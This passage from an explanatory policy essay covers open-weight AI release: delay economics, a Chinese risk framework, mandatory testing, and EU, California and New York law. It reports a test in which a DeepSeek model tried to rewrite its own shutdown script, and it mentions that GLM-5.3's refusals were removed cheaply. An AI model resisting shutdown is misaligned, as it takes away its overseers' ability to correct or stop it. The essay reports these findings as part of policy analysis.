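The delay leaves those users worse off. In the earlier example, an open model was worth 80 to a user, who would gain 55 by leaving a closed provider for it. If the previous open model is worth only 70, the user would gain 45 by leaving during the delay, so the closed provider can take up to 55 a year from the user instead of 45. Over six months, it can take an extra 5 from each user. The developer could offer the new model as a hosted service in the meantime, but customers couldn't move it to another host.

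A six-month delay would help far less against a biological threat. Amodei expects defences against a pandemic weapon to take years, and if they took three, the delay would still leave people exposed for two and a half. Withholding the weights until the defences exist would make more sense, but that could take a very long time. A developer that earned money from the hosted version would also have a reason to keep deciding that the defences weren't ready.

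### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published guidance on when developers should release weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set thresholds by considering four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** is where people use the model and what rules and oversight apply there. Once the weights are public, it could be almost anywhere.
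- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm. Open release reaches everyone from casual users to groups with a developer's resources.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible. For an open model, this means what a well-equipped attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or DNA screening. Open models can improve it by giving defenders better tools.

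A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the model's capabilities together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years.

Tse and colleagues would set the triggers at a lower level of ability for open models, because a closed provider's filters and account bans reduce some of the risk. As a hypothetical example, if a closed model needed extra safeguards once it could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the trigger for an open one might be 40%. The framework asks developers for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

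This judgement puts a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues can recommend measures only for parties other than the developer.

Z.ai publishes some of the leading open models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that it can meet. The framework presents GLM-5.3's staged release as an example to follow. It also says that an open model's remaining risk depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training. But Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals cheaply. The two-week delay gave defenders a small head start but did little to reduce the remaining risk.

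Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they examine because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and they keep the red lines on loss of control from an earlier framework that covers AI models in general.

In late November, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model under test tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. The result suggests that open release can remove a protection against loss of control as well as against misuse, although the test was far from a real loss of control and anyone running a single copy could unplug the machine. DeepSeek's policy, published about a week later, covers loss of control.

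### Testing every capable model

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called for mandatory testing of open and closed models. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, and would exempt weaker models such as those from startups and universities. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might do so at least for biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too.

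Mandatory tests could help open developers as well as restrict them. In July the American and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Such a result supports releasing a model much better than a general claim that openness is safe.

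The usual objection is that large companies can afford such tests and small ones can't. Mishcon de Reya raises it and thinks the right answer is to exempt less capable models, as long as AI labs don't set the threshold alone. If testing cost $2 million, it would add about 11% to the roughly $18 million it would cost to rent the chips for Apertus. But Apertus is far from the frontier, so it would presumably be exempt. Alibaba and Moonshot, which are much closer to the frontier, can afford the tests.

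The same safety test could stop many more open releases than closed ones. If a closed model gives dangerous answers about viruses, its developer can add a filter and test it again. The developer of an open model can't rely on a filter that users will remove, so it may have to train a new model on filtered data or keep the weights private.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a broader version of this complaint. It argues that closed developers can comply more easily with licensing, export controls and liability because they control how people use their models. It also argues that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence of harm, and that the best models at the time gave attackers only a negligible advantage. The hacking results of 2026 have made that last claim out of date. But the article accepts independent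 evaluation before release, with the findings shared with government institutes, and a written decision that accounts for the risks. It disagrees with Amodei more about when a bad result should block a release than about testing itself.

Holding open models to a stricter standard than closed ones is fair because the difference in control is real. But testers should also try hard to get past a closed model's filters, since a filter that fails half the time shouldn't pass.

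### How the law treats open releases

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all allow developers to release models openly without first getting a government's permission.

The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the required technical documentation, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, just as the developer of a closed model must.

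A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of tokens. For the larger version of Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Apertus used. K3 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway, because its licence requires large hosts to get a separate agreement.

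In the EU, someone who modifies an open model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes normally wouldn't take them on. Developers can't easily monitor an open model after release, so the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act puts more weight on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users, according to Özcan and colleagues.

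Open releases can also change the code's rules for closed models. Companies that sign the code need not apply its protections against theft to a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. That is reasonable, because a thief would gain little, but with each stronger open release, the code requires these protections for fewer closed models.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes no exception for open weights and counts publishing them as deploying a model. Developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Both laws mainly require companies to state their own rules and follow them, so a company could legally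 publish a dangerous model if its framework allowed it.

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the same estimate, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that, although later training also counts toward the total. One of the strongest open models may therefore fall outside California's law. The revenue threshold also favors developers that give their models away, because a lab can publish a dangerous model and earn very little from it. The EU's lower threshold covers more open models, but a lab with no customers or assets in Europe would have little reason to fear a fine, and people there could download its model as easily as anyone else.
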